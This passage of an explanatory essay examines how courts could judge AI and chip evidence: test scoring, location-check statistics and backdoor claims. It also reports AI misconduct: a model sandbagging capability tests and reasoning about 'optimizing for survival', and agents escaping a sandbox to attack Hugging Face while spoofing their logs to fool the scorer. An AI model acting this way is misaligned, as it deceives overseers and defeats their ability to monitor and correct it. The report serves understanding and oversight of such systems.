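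OpenAI's later actions also show that it could do more. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had paused some internal work on a new model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls, which it said required "substantial engineering work". Jurors might find that persuasive, but California courts generally do not admit later precautions as proof of earlier fault, because doing so would discourage companies from taking them. It would be easier to use the statements to show that the precautions were feasible, if OpenAI denied it.

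The February dispute might also come up. Fortune (2026) reported after the break-in that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly put in place its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The July attack shows that the danger those safeguards were meant to address was real, but not that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, because the agents ran on later models. OpenAI's February safety report had warned that a model with strong hacking skills could remove an obstacle to sabotage or escape inside the company. A lawyer would use that passage to show that OpenAI had notice of the risk. The Miami jury heard about other Autopilot crashes for the same purpose.

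### Why AI test evidence is hard to judge

In both disputes, a panel would hear test results from tests that the company designed, and small design decisions can move the scores a long way. For the simulated networks that GPT-5.3-Codex had to break into, OpenAI counted a scenario as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. On that measure the model solved 12 of 15 scenarios, and its predecessor 8. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

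chance of solving a scenario = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

| Chance of success on each attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 28% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 25% | 99% |

A model that succeeds one time in ten could therefore be scored accurately at either 10% or 81%. OpenAI's choice to count repeated attempts was cautious, since a real attacker can keep trying. Another of its tests, on flaws in web applications, measured success on a single attempt to see how consistent the model was. The expert in the invented hacking case who got 60% by allowing repeat attempts was using an ordinary method, but a juror who heard only the final figures would have no way to tell.

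Other, less visible choices also affect the results. On its biology tests, OpenAI counts a refusal to answer as a success when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, so that a cautious model doesn't look ignorant. It also conceded that its simulated networks had no defenders and less clutter than a real network, which makes attacks easier. But the tests used scripted scenarios and may miss skills that a real attacker would combine. Some of these choices could overstate a model's danger and others could understate it, and only a specialist could say which effect is larger. A lay panel can still ask who chose the settings, whether they chose them before seeing the results, and whether anyone outside the company got similar scores.

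Unlike hair or groundwater, an AI model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Apollo Research, which OpenAI let examine GPT-5.3-Codex before release, reported that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Apollo found a low overall rate of deceptive behaviour, so most scores probably reflect the model's abilities. But where a company benefits from low scores, a low score is weaker evidence than it looks, and cross-examining the witness who ran the test would not reveal whether the model had held back.

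The logs have a similar weakness. The July agents tried to alter the record of their own actions because they expected the scorer to read it. They developed a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another, and METR found clear signs of this in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the record showed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases found were small and obvious experiments. METR thinks larger deception would have left traces but could not rule it out. Lawyers normally prove a computer log genuine by having an employee testify that the system records events reliably, which would be hard to do for these logs.

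Nobody could read all the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the chunks of text that models process. METR's three researchers had only six days on OpenAI's premises, so they gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That OpenAI model also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The AI analysts made errors that took some time to catch, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's malicious change to a Hugging Face project without making clear that it was malicious. METR saw no sign that the analysts lied, but said it might not have detected lies.

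METR disclosed all of this, along with facts that a lawyer would use to question its independence. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and limited how many passages of the agents' raw reasoning METR could print. METR also wrote that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting. It stands by its conclusions. These disclosures make METR more believable, though admitting possible error did not always help the forensic witnesses in the mock trials.

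Security limits would keep some evidence from almost everyone. OpenAI's public safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex summarises an internal report that it withheld partly because attackers could use the details. METR could not question the main model behind the July attack, which OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted. That is a responsible way to handle a model that hacked another company, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the experiment. A court could order access under guard, but investigating would take time. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a proper investigation should include tracing the misbehaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the planned fixes would work, among other steps, and could take weeks or months.

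### Judge or jury

California's suit will probably never reach a jury. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that there is no right to a jury when the government sues under the unfair-competition law, even if it seeks civil penalties. The law's standards are deliberately broad, and the court thought judges should apply them with the flexibility courts have traditionally used to decide what is fair. Judges have also traditionally decided suits to stop a public nuisance. The title of the state's complaint includes "other equitable relief", which means remedies that judges, not juries, decide.

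Having a judge decide an AI case has some advantages, because a judge must give written reasons that a higher court can review. Other developers could learn what the law expects from a decision on OpenAI's sandbox, whereas manufacturers have learned very little from the Roundup verdicts. But a judge in San Francisco Superior Court starts with no more knowledge of AI agents than a juror and will have to choose between the same experts. It is less clear whether a judge or a jury would decide a suit that relied only on SB 53, because the 2020 ruling depended heavily on how broad the word "unfair" is, and a duty to follow a published document is much more specific.

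Federal law leans more toward juries. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant has a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud, because such a case closely resembles a traditional fraud suit and the penalties are meant to punish. The Court considered the subject again in June 2026 in *FCC v. AT&T*, a dispute over fines for how phone companies handled customers' location data. The federal constitutional right to a civil jury does not apply in state courts. If Congress created a federal regulator with the power to fine developers for misleading the public about safety, a jury might well have to decide a case that a Californian judge would decide alone.

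In the European Union, officials at the European Commission enforce the rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can appeal fines to the EU's judges, so no lay panel would be involved.

An advisory jury is a possible compromise, and OpenAI has already faced one. Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI as a nonprofit, sued it for abandoning its charitable mission. The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland in the spring of 2026, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and a jury whose verdict would only advise her. She kept out most of the argument about AI safety because the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed Musk, not whether its products were dangerous. Jurors asked questions about the technology anyway. In May, after less than two hours of deliberation, they found that Musk had sued too late.

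One of the most closely watched trials about an AI company was decided on whether the claim came too late. The jurors' speed is no sign of carelessness, because jurors who think a claim is late have no reason to consider the rest of the case. But the verdict is almost no evidence of how well jurors understand AI, because they never had to weigh a test result. Their questions suggest that they would have wanted a good deal of help if they had.

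A judge hearing the Hugging Face case could extend this arrangement. She might ask an advisory jury what an ordinary person would have understood from OpenAI's statements about sandboxes and monitoring, and when the company's staff first knew that agents were escaping. She could then appoint a neutral expert to assess whether the containment was adequate, and give the jurors the expert's report before asking them whether OpenAI had taken enough care. The jury's answers would not bind her, but if she disagreed with them she would have to explain why in public.

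## A dispute over an AI chip

Nobody outside OpenAI could examine the model behind the July attack. By contrast, anyone who buys an AI chip can take it apart, though very few people could understand what they found.

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a processor designed to stay within US limits on exports to China. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a chip or control it. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained technology for tracking the chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia answered the same evening that its chips gave nobody "any means for remote access or control". A summons is typically not a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip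 Backdoor Risks* (2025). The regulator had told Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over supporting material, and no public finding seems to have followed.

The regulator also said, correctly, that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking features. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make companies verify where their advanced chips are, to keep smugglers from sending them to China. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. By mid-November it was still not law, but the Senate was considering it for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill as drafted would let companies use site inspections, written company statements or location signals from the chips themselves.

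The industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has an interest in the bill and has nothing in writing. A lay panel could still weigh these conflicting accounts as well as any engineer.

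If the bill passed, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, would probably handle most violations. BIS can impose civil penalties itself, though the Supreme Court's recent rulings on the right to a jury may limit that power. The Justice Department brings criminal cases, which are the most likely to reach a jury.

### Chip suppliers in court

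No chip-smuggling case seems to have reached a jury verdict yet. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers five federal prosecutions with 14 defendants, and lists guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but no verdict. The first could come from one of the five, in which prosecutors allege that three men conspired to send about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China, including servers that Super Micro Computer had built around Nvidia chips. Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, has pleaded guilty, while Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges. Liaw is due in court in May 2027.

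Jurors would need little help understanding much of the evidence. Prosecutors say inspectors counted 2,107 servers that were really non-working dummies, and that a recording shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection.

Two American juries decided related cases in 2026. In January, a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict a former Google engineer of stealing documents about AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In November, after a trial of more than two months, a Brooklyn jury found the Chinese technology company Huawei guilty on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering, the broadest charge, according to Frank's *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges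 as Nvidia rival* (2026), which suggests that the jurors considered the counts separately. But both cases were mostly about theft and deception, and neither jury had to decide what a chip could do.

A case against a chip maker would probably also depend on people, because the maker's liability depends on what it knew. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and server makers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. Sellers must ask questions when there are suspicious signs, which BIS calls "red flags", and may not "self-blind" by avoiding the answers.

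Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced this question in Congress in December 2026. After 11 hours of questioning, he admitted that some chips had ended up in China but said in his defence that Nvidia did not know, according to Gioino's *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (2026). A Republican senator wants the Commerce Department's letters to the company, which would show what officials had told it. The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee has already accused Huang of "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026). Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant in the Super Micro case, but Super Micro's shareholders have sued the company. They claim that a former executive must have known about the illegal sales, as Morales reports in *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive's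 wife knew* (2026).

A supplier may also be held liable for what its customers do with the hardware. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let claims go ahead against Google over a chatbot made by another company, Character Technologies, without deciding whether Google was liable. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) explains that the claims rested partly on the cloud services and AI chips Google had provided. The court treated Google's help as more than an ordinary business service. A company that sold a standard chip and learned nothing more about its use would have a much better defence.

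### What a signature proves

The location signals in the US proposals would produce a kind of evidence that jurors have probably never seen. It starts with an attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret number, called a private key, into each chip and keeps a matching public key that anyone may see. To check a chip, a computer sends it a new random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the computer confirms the signature with the public key. Because the number is new, a recording of the chip's earlier answers would fail the check.

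A valid signature proves that someone or something holding the private key signed the message, but not that the chip signed it or that nobody has tampered with the chip. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* notes that someone with physical access to a chip can potentially obtain the keys stored on it. The paper proposes identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead, and reports accuracy of up to 100% in small-scale tests. A panel that hears this figure from a witness should ask how many chips were tested.

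Some attestations also describe the software that a chip is running. These descriptions are useful if the part of the chip that measures the software is sound, but a chip with a flaw in that part could sign a false description with a genuine key. The word "attestation" could also cause confusion, because the "company attestations" in the Chip Security Act are a company's statements about where its chips are and are not backed by cryptography. It would help if a judge used a different word for each.

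### What a reply time proves

An attestation does not say where the chip is. For that, a "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 1,000 km away. Erich Grunewald, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than it should be.

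A slow reply proves much less. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km of Singapore. It could be in southern China, or in a Malaysian data centre with a congested connection. The check hasn't ruled out China, and a lawyer could easily make that sound like proof that the chip is there. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports the bill, argues that a smuggler gains nothing by adding delay, because delay only widens the area where the chip might be. That is right, but a poor network also adds delay, so an honest owner with one would look suspicious.

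Smugglers would do better to speed up the reply. Avellar and Grunewald warn that they could use private cable routes to make a chip seem nearer than it is. This works if the operators of the check assumed the slower speeds of ordinary internet traffic, but not if they assumed the limit of 200 km per millisecond. Signals sent by microwave, however, travel at about 300 km per millisecond, which would increase the possible distance from 1,000 km to 1,500 km. Jurors don't need to follow the physics, but they need to hear which speed the expert assumed and why.

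Stealing the chip's key would defeat the check more thoroughly. A smuggler could put the key in a computer near the landmark server and the chip in China. The signature would be valid and the timing accurate, but the conclusion about the chip's location would be false. An attacker who took control of the server could also fake the measurements. The check gives no information while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse.

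Specialists disagree about whether the checks are worth having. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with chip makers' profits, and rate the method as highly effective. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the checks would produce useful leads but have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends following up the leads with physical inspections and having a certified third party run the servers. Nvidia is developing an optional location service that relies on its own servers, so the company could be supplying evidence about itself in a dispute over smuggled Nvidia chips.

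### What a flag means

Suppose a company has exported 100,000 chips and smugglers have moved 100 of them to China. A location check flags 95 of those 100, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 chips.

| | Moved | Not moved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

chance that a flagged chip moved = 95 ÷ 1,094 = about 9%

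If the government accused a data-centre company of letting one flagged chip go to China, the government's lawyer could truthfully tell the jury that the check gives the right answer for 99% of chips. Many jurors would conclude that the flagged chip had a 99% chance of being in China, which is close to the prosecutor's fallacy in the DNA trial. As with the rare brain bleeds, a check that never flagged anything would be right even more often, for 99.9% of chips.

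The data-centre company's lawyer could reply, just as truthfully, that 91% of the alarms are false, and then argue that the jury should ignore this one. That argument is the defence lawyer's fallacy, because the flag raised the chance that the chip was in China from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12. An inspector who visited only the flagged chips would find 95 of the 100 missing ones in 1,094 checks.

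To prevent both errors, the judge could ask the two experts to agree on one sentence before either testifies: "Of every 100 chips that this check flags, about 9 are in China and 91 are where they should be."

The sentence is only true of that particular group of chips, however, and the lawyers would probably argue hardest over the group. CSET says that nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved, so any expert who gives a figure like 9% has assumed a starting point. The same check gives very different answers when the starting point changes:

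| Share of similar chips that moved | Chance that a flagged chip moved |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 57% | 99% |

The last row uses a real allegation by Taiwanese prosecutors, reported by EconoTimes, that 74 of 130 servers (57%) in one case entered China. If the invented check flagged a server from that group, the flag would be close to conclusive. The panel would therefore have to decide whether the accused company's chips belong with all exported chips or with those of suspicious buyers, which is mostly a question about the buyer. In a case in Tampa, prosecutors say the buyer of the chips was a property company that had never completed a property deal, and a panel can see why that matters without understanding network delays.

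### When the same chip is flagged twice

A second flag can be strong confirmation if the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first. It would then flag about 90 of the 95 moved chips again but only about 10 of the 999 others, so a chip with two flags would have a 90% chance of being in China.

But false flags often have lasting causes. A data centre may sit at the end of a long cable route, or somebody may have entered the wrong address in the register. If all 999 false flags had such causes, the same chips would be flagged again the next day, and the chance would stay at about 9%. If half did, it would be about 15%. An expert who multiplied the two results together without checking for lasting causes could reach near-certainty from a single network fault.

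Likewise, a thousand flags from one data centre may amount to a single piece of evidence, because all the chips share a connection. A panel could ask whether the second check used a different server and route or, better, whether anybody visited the site. An inspector should also test that the machines work and have some of the chips sign a new challenge, since stickers with serial numbers are easy to move.

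Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that honest companies would have to spend time and money on false positives while skilled smugglers carried on. In the invented case, 999 of the 1,094 follow-ups would concern chips that had not moved. Whether that burden is reasonable is a political judgement. In court, a 9% chance that a chip moved falls far short of proof, but it may well be a good enough reason to ask where the chip is. If an exporter received the flag and did nothing for six months, a jury could decide whether that was "self-blinding" without determining where the chip was.

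### A claim about hidden circuits

The Chinese regulator's claim about the H20 would be much harder for a lay panel to judge. An expert can state the reliability of a location check in one sentence, but may not be able to do the same for a circuit that its designer has hidden. Specialists could strip a chip layer by layer, photograph each layer under an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design files. That destroys the chip, and the files belong to Nvidia. A modern AI chip also has tens of billions of transistors to check. A back door might be in the chip's software, which the photographs would not show, or it might stay inactive until it received a secret message.

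A search that found nothing would therefore prove little, but a discovery could settle the matter. If the regulator's experts shut down an H20 from another building while the panel watched, the jurors would understand what they had seen. They would still need to know that the chip was an ordinary one from a shop or warehouse and that nobody had altered it first.

Without such a demonstration, a panel could still compare the claim with what the American experts had written. Avellar and Grunewald report that an early version of the reply-time check has worked on Nvidia's H100, a close relative of the H20. Chips can therefore reveal their approximate location through features that Nvidia openly describes, with no hidden circuit. On remote shutdown, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the American research institute IAPS, describes locking chips remotely as something regulators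 might do in the future, once designers add new mechanisms. The regulator did not say which experts it meant. If it had this kind of paper in mind, it mistook a proposal for an existing feature, an error any careful reader could have caught.

A panel could also read closely Nvidia's denial that its chips have backdoors or kill switches. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* distinguishes optional software that the user controls from a switch wired into the chip, which it compares to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia's later location service is optional, so it doesn't contradict the denial, although The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* says it has aroused suspicion in Beijing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, makes a similar distinction. Its *The Chip Security Act* quotes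 a clause saying that the bill does not require mechanisms that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A lay reader can apply these distinctions to a feature once an expert has explained who can turn it on.

A panel would probably discount both sides for their interests, since Nvidia wants to keep selling chips and China has its own chip makers to promote, including Huawei. The result might then depend mostly on which side had to prove its case. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks. A panel that demanded proof of safety, as the Cambridge board did, would have to rule against every chip on the market, because no company can prove that its chips have no hidden circuits. An American jury would expect the accuser to prove the claim, and on the public evidence the regulator would lose.
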